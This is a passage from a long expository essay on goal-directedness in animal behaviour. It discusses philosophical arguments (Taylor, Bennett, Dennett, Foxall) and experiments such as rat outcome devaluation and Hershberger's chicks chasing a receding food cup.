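An absent object is less of a problem in the maze, where a behaviourist can explain a run to an empty dish by the food that earlier runs led to. She can't explain the knight's search this way, because no search for the Grail has ever succeeded. She can observe what he does with the cups he finds, and perhaps predict which cup would make him stop looking. But a good enough forgery would also make him stop, even though he was searching for the real Grail.

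Scheffler's other example was a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but its crouching doesn't rule out that it is after a bird. That it would chase a mouse if one appeared doesn't show that a mouse is its goal because, as Scheffler noted, it would also go for a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there for cream.

Tugby doubts that better conditional statements will solve the problem. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment one came out. The cat would then leave the mouse alone. We could say that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way, but then we would have to specify what counts as getting in the way, and there are too many possible obstacles to list. If an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the statement means only that the cat would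 catch the mouse unless it didn't. Tugby instead considers whether being directed at a goal is a real property of a system, one that explains what the system would do and isn't defined by it.

Docility offers a partial answer that these accounts leave out. The cat would drink cream wherever it found it, but it probably keeps crouching at this hole because mice have come out of such places. The crouching should die out if the experimenter blocks every mousehole and leaves the cream, but continue if she removes the cream and leaves the mice. These changes test what the crouching depends on, as Perry had suggested, and not just what the cat would pursue.

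The answer works only if the behaviour can change with its results. It doesn't help with a cat that crouches by instinct whatever happens, or with Ehring's bird if it strikes in the same way all its life. Some recent philosophers look for error within the creature's own activity. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, discuss infants who have found a toy several times in one place, then see someone hide it in another, but still reach for the first. In their view, the infant's habits and goals no longer match. This gives a sense in which the reach is a mistake without appealing to evolution, but it applies only to creatures with several habits that can conflict.

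### Measuring goal-directedness

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set aside the search for a definition and measured persistence and plasticity in cases where most people would agree that there is a goal. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the probability that a random move would be towards the goal. If half of all random moves would be, and 52 moves in 100 are, then P = (0.52 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.04. Plasticity is 1/S, where S is how much the length of the path grows for each extra unit of starting distance. A creature that always takes the straightest path has a plasticity of 1.

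Lee and McShea applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant concentrated at one end. The bacteria swim in straight runs separated by random turns. Their persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel. A plasticity score requires a finishing line, so Lee and McShea chose one arbitrarily. The score was 0.714 with the line in one position and 0.502 with it closer to the source.

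They also asked a person to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by touch, moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Over 40 runs, persistence at moderate distances ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, but plasticity was only 0.176. The person usually moved towards the heat once it was close enough to feel, but had often wandered a long way before that. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that its two components, persistence and plasticity, can vary independently. They don't conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people, since the tasks were so different.

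Researchers can't use these measures to discover a goal, because they have to specify one before they can count any move as good. The bacteria got a plasticity score for reaching a line that meant nothing to them. The plasticity calculation also included only the bacteria that reached the line, so it doesn't solve the problem of failure. And the person's moves were better than chance even out of range of the heat, probably because someone near the edge of the plate tends to move back towards the middle. Lee and McShea suggest comparing successive generations of floor-sweeping robots in the same way, and other researchers have since proposed formal measures for AI systems.

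A researcher could still use the measures to compare candidate goals by calculating persistence for several possible end states, rearranging the surroundings, and seeing which scores stay high. But this probably wouldn't narrow the candidates to one. The chemical in the channel attracts *E. coli*, although the bacteria can't metabolise it. They are certainly swimming towards a higher concentration of the chemical, but the researcher can't tell from their path whether their goal is the chemical or food that they fail to get.

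### The ends that remain

The T-maze experiment also leaves several possible goals. Even after the experimenter has shown that the rat will cross hurdles and change its route to reach food, its goal might be the taste, the chewing or the relief of hunger. She can rule out some of these with ordinary experiments, such as offering a sweetener with no calories, without having to say what the rat believes.

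Further experiments can't settle which of two descriptions of the same thing to use, such as "the east arm" and "the arm painted on Tuesday". The behaviourist doesn't need to choose, because a goal-directed description is true under either name, but someone who says what the rat *wants* has to choose one.

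## The argument that goals need intentional description, and the replies

An experimenter can say that a rat's behaviour is directed at the food in the east arm without deciding how the rat thinks of the food or the arm. Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) is a well-known attempt to show otherwise. Taylor held that anyone who explains behaviour by a goal has to consider how the animal sees its situation, and that learning theorists do this while claiming not to.

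### Taylor's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. To explain behaviour by a goal is to say that it occurred because the situation required it for that goal.
2. An animal can act only on the situation as it sees it, so "required" has to mean required as the animal sees it.
3. An explanation by goals is therefore an intentional explanation.
4. Learning theorists sort stimuli and responses by what they mean to the animal, although they claim to sort them in physical terms.
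5. So their accounts of what an animal has learned contain the intentional descriptions they wanted to avoid.

Ayers quotes Taylor's formula for the first step. If G is the goal, B the behaviour and S the state of affairs beforehand, then B happened because S "was such that it required B for G to come about". In the T-maze, G is getting food, B is running east, and S is the layout of the maze with food in the east arm. The present layout causes the run, not the future meal. Taylor therefore thought that such explanations were causal and testable. He denied only that they were mechanistic, by which he meant causal explanations that don't mention goals.

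"Required" is too strong. If two routes to the food are open, neither is required. Taylor could say that the rat's goal is to get food by this route, but then the explanation comes close to repeating what the rat did. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, builds on Taylor's account but asks only that the behaviour would bring about the goal. Read literally, this condition implies that the rat will take both routes. Either version needs a rule for choosing between routes, such as taking the shorter one, but this seems easy to add, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

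D. H. Mellor accused Taylor of two fallacies in 1968, and Holborow (1970) defended the book in *Mellor's Mistakes about Taylor's The Explanation of Behaviour*. The replies most relevant to learning concern how an animal sees its situation and how experimenters classify stimuli and responses.

### What the rat has to register

Suppose the experimenter moves the food to the west arm overnight. Getting the food now requires running west, but the trained rat runs east. Taylor's formula is false for this rat unless "required" means required as the rat sees it.

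Bennett makes the same point with a secret arrangement like the one that dropped food when the rat touched the north wall twice. No animal will do what such an arrangement requires unless something informs it. So Taylor is right that an explanation by goals has to mention what information the animal has.

Whether this makes the explanation intentional depends on what it takes to have information. Bennett says that a fact may be "registered" on an animal, and he treats belief as a special kind of registration that differs from the rest in degree. Dennett doesn't think there is a neutral sense of having information that could explain behaviour. He imagines a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English. The sheikh possesses the information in some sense, but not one that would explain anything he does. A chess computer has to possess information in a stronger sense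 for that information to explain its moves, and Dennett thinks this stronger sense is already an analogue of belief.

The sheikh example shows that storing information is not enough, but what is missing might be less than belief. The information might only have to affect behaviour, as a thermostat's temperature reading does. Dennett then says that a computer's goals need intentional description "in a similar way", but gives no separate argument for this. That is weak support for a claim that would rule out Tolman's whole approach.

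In his later *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) shows how an observer can allow for an animal's errors without first asking what it believes. His "comparison set" contains all the situations that resemble the animal's present one, given its senses and how it sorts stimuli, and in which it really could get food. A rat that runs to an empty dish moves in a way that would probably have got it food in those other situations.

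The same idea gives a behaviourist a reason to call a press on a dummy lever a mistake, since the press would have worked in the situations that the dummy resembles. The experimenter can run discrimination tests to find out which situations the rat treats as similar.

Bennett thinks that when behaviour fits the pattern, we are entitled to say that the animal thinks it will get food, so he is not trying to avoid talking about beliefs. He also simplifies by imagining an animal whose goals never change or conflict. Dennett explains why this simplification matters. If a man wants to stay dry, his standing under a tree suggests that he believes it is raining, but any evidence that he wants to stay dry depends in turn on what he believes. An experimenter can partly escape this circle with a rat by depriving it of food for a fixed number of hours, but would have more trouble doing so with the man.

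Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, reverses the order of Taylor's second step. For Stout, the most basic explanation of an action cites reasons outside the agent, and explanations by psychological states depend on it. The action comes from a process that adapts its results to whatever it is objectively rational to do. Applied to the maze, this would mean that we can speak of a rat expecting food in the east only because its runs tend to follow the food when somebody moves it. The rat's expectation might still explain its run to the empty dish, but we would have identified the goal first, from how its behaviour adapts to the facts.

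### Sorting stimuli and responses

Taylor's fourth step concerns learning itself, to which he devotes chapters called "The Determinants of Learning" and "What is Learned?". In a passage that Ayers quotes, he points out that animals can learn to react to the number of items in front of them rather than their shape or size, or to how the items are arranged. Suppose a rat learns to choose whichever card has three dots on it, however large or scattered the dots are. If it later learns to choose the card with the largest dots, it is responding to something different about the same cards. In ordinary speech, we would say that it now sees them differently. Taylor concludes that nobody can define a stimulus by the environment or by physiology alone.

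He makes a similar point about responses. Animals readily replace one way of reaching a goal with another, so to say that an animal has acquired a response is often to say that it has learned to bring about some outcome.

Taylor is right about both, but his conclusion doesn't follow. "Has three dots on it" describes a card, and it stays true whatever else we call the card. The experimenter does have to find out from the rat's choices that they depend on the number of dots, but this is a fact about the rat only in that it concerns which feature of the cards affects what the rat does. Ayers similarly replies that an experimenter can take the machinery of perception for granted, however complex it is, and still work out which changes in the environment led to a change in behaviour.

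The earlier example of the closed switch under the lever showed that describing a response by its result needn't attribute a goal to the rat. Place (1973), in *Mentalism and the Explanation of Behaviour 1*, illustrates the same point for people with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house, and somebody else has poisoned the water. The man is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household, whether or not he intends to do these things. Place adds that a stone can break a window in the same sense.

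Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, uses Taylor's own analysis to argue against his claim that behaviourist research programmes share a mechanistic orientation. Ringen thinks the analysis gives limited support to Skinner's remark that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". Skinner defined an operant by its effect and explained its frequency by its past consequences, and an explanation that refers to what behaviour brings about is not obviously mechanistic in Taylor's sense.

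But Skinner meant past consequences, whereas Taylor's formula refers to what the situation requires now. Both accounts predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes. If the usual route to the food is closed, an animal governed only by past consequences should try whatever worked before in similar conditions, while an animal that sees what the new situation requires might do something it has never done.

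This is presumably why Taylor appeals to insight and improvisation. In insight, an animal solves a problem suddenly, without first hitting on the solution by chance. In improvisation, it finds a new means to a familiar end. Macfarlane's rats, which kept to the correct path when they had to wade instead of swim, are a modest example. Such cases are a serious problem for anyone who explains every act by the reinforcement of earlier acts just like it, but less of a problem for behaviourism in general. Hull could derive some switching between routes from habits, and Dennett's "inner environment" could select an untried action by a process he describes in purely causal terms.

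### Hamlyn on conditioning

Hamlyn doubted whether "conditioning" explains anything. According to Ayers, Hamlyn allowed that the word might have some explanatory use in Pavlov's physiological work, where it referred to a mechanism in the nervous system. But in most experiments, observers see only that a response has become more probable. If "conditioning" just means this increase, it can't explain the increase. If it means some hidden connection, behaviourists need to say what that connection is.

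Hamlyn also objected to the term "stimulus generalisation", which psychologists use when an animal responds to something that resembles the stimulus it was trained with. He thought that what matters here is how the animal perceives its situation, and that the term leaves this out. He also thought that reinforcement by food can't fully explain why a rat presses a lever unless we add that the rat wants food and sees that pressing produces it. He asked why it should otherwise go on pressing.

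One reply is that an animal may persist in something for reasons other than seeing that it will get what it wants. The Brelands' pigs, for example, kept rooting at their coins although this delayed their food. Hamlyn is right, though, that naming a change doesn't explain it, and De Houwer and colleagues would agree, since they want researchers to identify learning before they explain it. But someone who calls a dog's salivation at a light conditioned is still claiming that the dog salivates because the light and food occurred together, which could turn out to be false.

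Ayers's own reply is that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. Suppose a child in a supermarket asks for candy, his parent refuses, and he yells "I want candy!" again and again. One question is what reason he has for yelling, and the answer may be that he believes he will get the candy if he keeps going. The other is how he came to behave like this, and the answer may be that his parent has given in before. Ayers adds that the second answer needs evidence about this particular child. If the yelling stops when the parent no longer rewards it, that does not show that rewards started it.

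This works for many cases, but the answers are not always independent. Suppose the child knows that the shop has run out of candy but yells just as much. His history could still explain the yelling, but it would no longer be plausible that he yells because he thinks it will get him candy. Williamson, in *Mechanism and Rationality*, defends the much stronger view that mechanistic and intentional explanations of behaviour are incompatible. A definition of learning doesn't need to settle that dispute. An observer who reports that the child yells more often because his parent has given in has taken no position on the child's reasons.

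### Expecting food in the arm painted on Tuesday

Dennett's substitution test seems to favour Taylor, because we can't freely replace "the east arm" with "the arm painted on Tuesday" in a report of what the rat expects. But if the difference between these phrases reflects a fact about the rat, and not just about how we talk, then something the rat could do should show which description is right.

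For some pairs of descriptions, an experiment can give evidence of which one fits the rat's expectation. Suppose that the east arm of the maze is nearest the window and is also the only arm that smells of paint. After training, the experimenter moves the smell to the west arm. If the rat follows the smell, that is a good reason to say that it had expected food in the arm that smelled of paint, and not in the arm nearest the window, even though both phrases referred to the same arm during training.

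Bennett describes a similar test for a monkey that gives an alarm call. The monkey might mean to get others to climb a tree, or to get them to believe that a leopard is near. If it calls only when the others should climb, it is enough to say that it wants them to climb. If it also calls when they could use the news of a leopard in other ways, there is some reason to mention the leopard when describing what it wants. Bennett thinks that, for animals without language, this is as near as we can get to the belief.

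These tests work only for differences that the animal can detect. A rat might be able to tell fresh paint from old, but nothing it does could show that it expects food in "the arm painted on Tuesday" rather than "the arm painted two days after Sunday". A person with a calendar could believe one without the other, at least for a moment. For the rat, there seems to be no fact that would make one phrase more accurate than the other.

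The behaviourist can also report the result of the paint test without intentional terms. The rat goes to whichever arm smells of paint, and this remains true if we call the smell by its chemical name. A critic may feel that this report leaves out why the rat goes there, which is that it expects food. But the critic's evidence for preferring the description "the arm that smells of paint" to "the arm nearest the window" is the same behaviour that the behaviourist has reported.

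In *Conceptual analysis and the behaviourist repudiation of mentalism*, Ullin Place objects that mental language relies on quoting what the agent has said or might be expected to say. This would explain why the paint test can't decide between finer descriptions of what the rat expects. On this view, Ana's wish to thank the neighbour who returned her wallet is opaque because she would put it in those words and not in others. A rat has no words to quote, so any precision beyond what the rat can discriminate comes from the person describing it. But the paint test does seem to show something about the rat, so its lack of words can't mean that every description of its expectations is equally good.

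Opacity isn't a reliable sign of mental content. Bennett notes that some opaque sentences are not intentional. For example, "eight is necessarily greater than seven" is true, but it becomes false if "eight" is replaced with "the number of planets", even though there are eight planets. The sentence doesn't ascribe a belief or desire to anyone. Bennett also doubts that the opacity test helps people who study animals.

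### When a description by goals is worth having

Bennett thinks researchers need a rule for deciding when to use intentional descriptions, and he bases it on what they add to an account of the mechanism. For a thermostat, the mechanism accounts for every case, because the same kind of input always produces the same kind of output. It adds nothing to say that the thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees and perceives that it is colder.

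An animal that escapes from leopards could be like this too. Suppose a certain smell always sets off the same muscle movements, which usually take the animal out of danger. Bennett would then drop the claim that it is trying to avoid leopards. To test the claim, an experimenter has to give the animal other signs of a leopard and put it in places where it needs different movements to get away. If it copes with these as well, the episodes may have nothing in common except that there were signs of a leopard and the animal did something likely to avoid one.

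Under Bennett's "unity condition", an intentional description is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. Each episode, such as an escape, may still have a complete chemical explanation. If one mechanistic generalisation covers all the episodes, it takes precedence because it is more basic, and Bennett is inclined to say the same if two or three together cover them.

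This condition helps because it turns a dispute about wording into one about evidence. But a behaviourist could respond with a different kind of generalisation. Meehl's Martian used seeds to strengthen lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling, which have little in common as movements, but one law covers all three without mentioning what the rat wants. So a varied set of trained responses isn't enough to justify an intentional description. The rat would have to do something that suits a new situation before food has strengthened that response.

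Bennett's condition also counts against Taylor's conclusion about learning. In a T-maze with a fixed start, the rule "turn right at the junction" describes every correct run. A rat can therefore make nine correct runs in ten without doing anything that would justify saying what it wants. If the performance criterion presupposed an intentional description, a rat could meet it only if such a description were true of it.

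### Dennett against Skinner

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we use the state of the hardware and the laws of nature to calculate its move. From the design stance, we assume that the program will work as designed and trace its instructions to the resulting move. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer is rational, ascribe goals and information to it, and work out its best move. Only the intentional stance is practical for someone playing against a good chess computer.

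For Dennett, something is an "intentional system" only in relation to the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it, so he does not claim that the computer really has beliefs. His charge that experimenters of every school rely on intentional expectations therefore means only that they use a way of predicting animals that usually works.

He does think that Skinner's laws depend on it. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and somebody moves the bar an inch further away. If the laws were about bodily motions, the mouse should take four steps and jab its nose at the air, but it will surely take a fifth step.

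Skinner can reply that he defined the response by its effect, but Dennett has a second example that addresses this. A man learns to push the button under the longer of two pictures. He then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines make one look longer than it is. He will choose the line that *seems* longer, although he would be immune to the illusion if training had taught him to choose the one that *is* longer.

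A behaviourist need not assume that someone trained to produce a result will produce it in all conditions. In a separate experiment, she could have the man match each arrow with a plain line, and then predict that he will push the button under the arrow he matched with the longer line. Dennett needs similar information, because nobody could work out from the man's desires and rationality alone that arrowheads affect how long a line looks.

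Dennett (1978), in *Skinner skinned*, looks for the best reason behind Skinner's hostility to mental terms. Skinner complained at various times that mental events are private, internal or merely inferred, but he also conceded that science can deal with things of each kind. Dennett thinks Skinner's real insight was that psychology can't explain intelligence by assuming it, which is also why Dennett keeps a law of effect. If we say that Tom is on the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes Macy's is uptown, we assume that Tom is intelligent enough to infer that the bus will take him there.

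Dennett thinks Skinner was wrong to conclude that intentional terms have no place in psychology. Geneticists made progress for years using the idea of a gene before they knew what genes were. Dennett thinks psychologists can likewise speak of an animal's beliefs for now, provided somebody eventually describes a mechanism that does the same job.

Dennett also accuses Skinner of confusing explaining something with explaining it away. Skinner once had students watch a pigeon being conditioned to turn in a clockwise circle. They said that the pigeon expected or hoped for food, and Skinner pointed out that he had a simpler explanation. Dennett agrees that the students were wrong, but only because Skinner's explanation was so simple. If it had filled hundreds of pages with complex inner mechanisms, they could fairly have concluded that the pigeon was rather clever. A simple explanation is also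 the right one for the behaviour of the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects again. On one occasion it did this forty times.

This part of Dennett's argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that a behavioural definition of learning refers to what the rat wants. Ayers thinks Dennett misunderstood Skinner's project, which was mainly about how changes in reinforcement affect the *rate* of a response. The prediction that a hungry rat will press a bar may be intentional, but researchers have to measure how much faster the rat will press when food follows every tenth press instead of every fiftieth.

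As in the T-maze, the experimenter's guess about what her animals want is part of the experiment's design, not of the performance criterion. The Brelands presumably expected hungry pigs to carry coins for food, and when this expectation failed, they could still count the coins a pig had delivered. But they needed some view about what the pigs wanted in order to tell whether a slow pig had forgotten its task, had lost interest in the food, or could not stop rooting.

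### Missing histories

The critics have a stronger case when behaviourists try to explain behaviour outside the laboratory. Dennett imagines being robbed for the first time and handing over his wallet. Skinner has to say that something similar happened in the past, and that handing things over was reinforced, but nobody has any record of this. The past events are supposed to resemble the robbery in whatever way the theory needs, so citing them is like explaining why opium puts people to sleep by its "sleep-producing power". Besides, when someone threatened him before, apologising may have worked. According to Dennett, his experience taught him to do what he believes the person threatening him wants.

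Dennett adds a case in which nobody could recover the history. Two chess computers that adjust their play according to results spend a night playing each other, and no one records the games. In the morning, an opponent can still predict their moves by looking for good ones. A follower of Skinner could make the same predictions, but only by first looking for good moves and then inferring that such moves must have been reinforced overnight.

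Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, takes a similar problem as a reason to extend behaviourism. He accepts that Skinner's approach predicts and influences behaviour, including outside the laboratory, but thinks it leaves three gaps in explanation. It relates behaviour to the environment but doesn't explain behaviour at the level of the person. It doesn't account for the continuity of someone's behaviour across times and places. It also gives no way to limit interpretations of complex behaviour, since different causes can produce the same result. Behaviourists tend to fill these gaps with intentional language, or assume that a suitable learning history must exist.

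Foxall thinks writers who describe goals in intentional language are right to do so and should admit that they are using it. He also argues that, because such language is opaque, it can't be translated into other terms without adding information.

This is a good reason to use intentional descriptions for people whose pasts we don't know and who can tell us how they see things, but it doesn't show that the definition of learning depends on them. By Foxall's own account, behaviourists can identify without such language the environmental events that behaviour depends on, and a behavioural definition of learning requires little more. The gaps are also much smaller in the T-maze, where the experimenter has recorded every run the rat has made and every meal it found there.

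## Testing whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome

Experimenters use outcome devaluation to test whether a rat is running for food or out of habit. After training, they make the food unattractive and see whether the rat still runs. The test is needed because even a complete record of the rat's runs and meals doesn't show why it is running.

### Spoiling the food

The experiment usually has three stages.

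1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat some pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions, the rat avoids the pellets.
3. The experimenter gives the rat the lever again and counts its presses, but the presses no longer produce any food.

If the rat used to press for the sake of the pellets, it should now press less. If it had only acquired a tendency to press when it was hungry and saw the lever, the illness has not weakened that tendency, and the rat should press as much as before.

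Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two experiments of this kind. Their rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and also received another type that didn't depend on pressing. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group to the free food. In the test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite or a bad memory of being ill can't easily explain the difference. It seems to depend on which food the pressing had produced.

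### Why the test gives no food

If the experimenter left the feeder on during the test, the rat would press, get a pellet it now disliked, and press less. Thorndike's law of effect could explain that drop, because an unpleasant result would have followed the press. With the feeder off, no press ever leads to a disliked pellet. Pressing can then drop at once only if what the rat learned about pressing somehow combines with what it later learned about the pellets.

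In an experiment reported in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They worked first for water and then, in a single session, for sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after the sugar session. The others received it six hours later, which in earlier experiments had been too late to put rats off the sugar. During the sugar session, the two groups had responded at similar rates, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times.

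The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the other rats did, but the first action just as often. In a later session, when they could earn sugar again, these rats soon performed both actions less often. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded session would have missed the difference between the two actions.

The first action was not necessarily a habit, though. In a second experiment, all the rats received lithium chloride straight after the sugar session, and half of them tasted sugar again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than the others did. Balleine and colleagues think a rat has to discover by tasting the sugar that it is now unpleasant before the aversion affects actions further from the reward. They call this "incentive learning".

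Robert Rescorla had found that a single illness could reduce lever pressing and chain pulling without the rats tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that his apparatus explains the disagreement. Their earlier rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's had no panel, so the press or pull was closer to the reward. In any case, a rat that keeps pressing in the test may be acting out of habit, or may not yet have learned that it no longer likes the food.

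### How an action becomes a habit

Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, varied how much rats practised pressing a lever for food before he devalued the food. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, while those that had made 500 showed no detectable change. The rats with more practice seemed to have shifted from pressing for the food to pressing out of habit.

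A performance criterion would not reveal this change. Suppose an experimenter counts a rat as having learned to press the lever if it presses ten times a minute, and two rats reach twenty. In the test after devaluation, one presses five times a minute and the other still presses twenty. Both had met the criterion and learned to press the lever. The experimenter would be wrong only if she took the criterion to show that both had learned to press *for pellets*.

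Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits develop when an animal stops experiencing the relation between how often it responds and how much reward it gets. This may matter more than the amount of practice. Suppose one rat earns a pellet for every ten presses. It gets one pellet a minute if it presses 10 times and three if it presses 30 times. For another rat, one pellet becomes available each minute and the next press delivers it. This rat gets about one pellet a minute at either rate, so it has less opportunity to notice that the pellets depend on pressing. On Dickinson's account, the second rat should form a habit sooner, even if both have made the same number of rewarded presses.

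Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the opposite result to Adams's. They used two actions and two outcomes, for example pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter devalues one outcome, then lets the rat choose between the two actions without rewarding either. Since the rat is in the same box and equally hungry for both actions, a general loss of energy can't explain why it avoids one of them. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a version with two levers, in which the rat first eats as much as it likes of one food, then typically presses more on the lever that used to produce the other.

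Dickinson's account might explain why these rats didn't form habits. A rat that switches between a lever and a chain regularly experiences periods when it isn't pressing and gets no pellets, whereas a rat with only a lever may press so steadily that it rarely has such periods.

Even when devaluation works, rats often press the lever less but don't stop. In the lecture notes *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*, Butterfill asks why devaluation should affect a habit at all, and why an action done for the food should continue. Butterfill's answer is that habitual and goal-directed processes can both control the same action. There may therefore be no simple answer to whether a lever press is "really" a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) even reports that, in the same test, one response was sensitive to devaluation while another was not.

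Experimenters have found a similar division in the maze. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze have different sensitivities to devaluation of expected outcome* (2018) combined devaluation with the test in which rats start from the opposite side. Whether the rats went to the place where they had found food depended on how much they currently valued it, but whether they made the practised turn did not. So after a large meal, a rat in a T-maze might stop going to that place but still turn right.

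### Breaking the link between pressing and food

Devaluation changes only the value of the outcome, whereas *contingency degradation* changes only the outcome's relation to the action. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals in goal-directed behavior* explains that, after training, the experimenter also delivers the reward independently of the action, and the animal becomes less likely to perform the action.

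Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance in any other second. The difference that pressing makes is

0.05 − 0 = 0.05.

The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that a second without a press also has a 5% chance of producing one. The difference is now

0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

Food still follows presses as often as it did before. If food simply strengthened whatever came just before it, the rat should keep pressing. A drop in pressing suggests that the rat is sensitive to whether pressing affects its chance of getting food.

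A rat might press less when food is free for less interesting reasons, such as spending more time eating. Giving the rat two actions, each for a different food, also helps here. The experimenter can make one food free, leave the other available only for work, and see which action the rat avoids. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* (2018) used both devaluation and degradation on the same rats. The rats chose between a lever and a tilting device and received no food during the choice.

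Researchers in this field call an action "goal-directed" if it depends both on its causal link to the outcome and on the outcome's current value. This standard is stricter than Tolman's criteria of persistence and docility. A rat may meet Tolman's criteria by taking detours and getting better at reaching food, yet keep running to where the food is when it no longer wants any.

### Belief and desire

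In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these two tests into a standard for explaining an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. An action meets the standard only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the result. For example, a rat must press a lever because it believes that pressing causes access to food and because it wants the food.

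Degradation tests whether the animal believes that its action produces the outcome, and devaluation tests whether it desires that outcome. A rat passes both tests if it presses a lever less when pressing no longer affects whether it gets pellets, and also when the pellets become unattractive. Heyes and Dickinson require the belief and desire to work together rationally, so it isn't enough for the animal to have both and happen to press the lever.

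Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, had already complained that neither Dennett nor the zoologist Donald Griffin gave researchers adequate guidance on which behaviour does not deserve an intentional description. One of Griffin's examples was the caddis fly larva, which builds a case from pieces of leaf. If someone cuts off the front of the case, the larva cuts pieces in different shapes and restores the case's staggered edge. Griffin thought this suggested intentional action.

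The larva's repairs are flexible, but our readiness to see intentions in them isn't good evidence that the larva has any. Heyes points to experiments in which people attributed intentions to triangles and circles moving in a film. Under the 1990 proposal, researchers would have to test whether the larva's cutting depends on the results of the cutting and on their value to the larva. That sounds difficult, but it at least gives them something to look for.

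### Chicks that chased their food away

Heyes and Dickinson's best-known example of behaviour that fails the belief test comes from Hershberger's *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986). Forty hungry chicks had learned to eat from a food cup. Hershberger then put each chick in a straight runway where a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick.

For twenty chicks, the food cup moved twice as far as the chick did, in the same direction. If a chick starts 50 cm from the cup and walks 10 cm towards it, the cup moves 20 cm away and the gap grows to 60 cm. If the chick walks 10 cm away, the cup follows by 20 cm and the gap shrinks to 40 cm. To reach the food, the chick has to walk away from it. For the other twenty chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick did, so walking 10 cm towards it would reduce a 50 cm gap to 45 cm.

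Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, while for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far: trials successful | Cup moved twice as far: trials successful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| All visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched off the tracking device at the end, all four groups reached the food in at least 96% of trials. The chicks that had failed could evidently walk, recognise the cup and eat from it. But in the earlier trials they had kept running after the cup, which drove it away.

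The chicks' behaviour was persistent and looked aimed at food. For Heyes and Dickinson, though, it doesn't show a belief that approaching gives access to food, because the chicks kept approaching when this had the opposite effect. Their approach wasn't sensitive enough to its consequences to justify explaining it by such a belief, although the chicks may still have wanted food.

Some details complicate the case. When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks at some point met a performance criterion of four consecutive successes from the farthest starting position. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where the chick and the cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk there. Then they began to turn towards the cup too soon, and their performance declined even though the task had not changed.

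One of the chicks whose whole surroundings moved did much better than the others. It moved sideways until the glitter tape was in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. Hershberger noticed that it succeeded by not looking at the food cup. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, it too started chasing the cup, but soon went back to moving sideways. So at least one chick learned a way round the problem, though it still couldn't approach the cup normally.

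Hershberger drew a different conclusion from the chase. He thought that a chick intends to see the cup get closer, and that its legs automatically correct the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the strange runway, each correction makes the error bigger, as it would for a torpedo with its rudder connected backwards. On this view, the chase is evidence of how the chick carries out an intention.

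He could be partly right, and so could Heyes and Dickinson, because they mean different things by an intention. A chick might have a target that its movements normally bring closer, without any belief about what its movements do. That isn't enough for an intentional action by Heyes and Dickinson's standard, but it is close to what Rosenblueth and colleagues meant by purpose.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

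The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a claim about one of an animal's beliefs without assuming something about its other beliefs and desires. If a chick keeps approaching, it may lack the belief being tested, or the experimenter may be wrong about what else it believes or wants. They also thought Heyes and Dickinson had paid too little attention to animals' evolution and natural surroundings.

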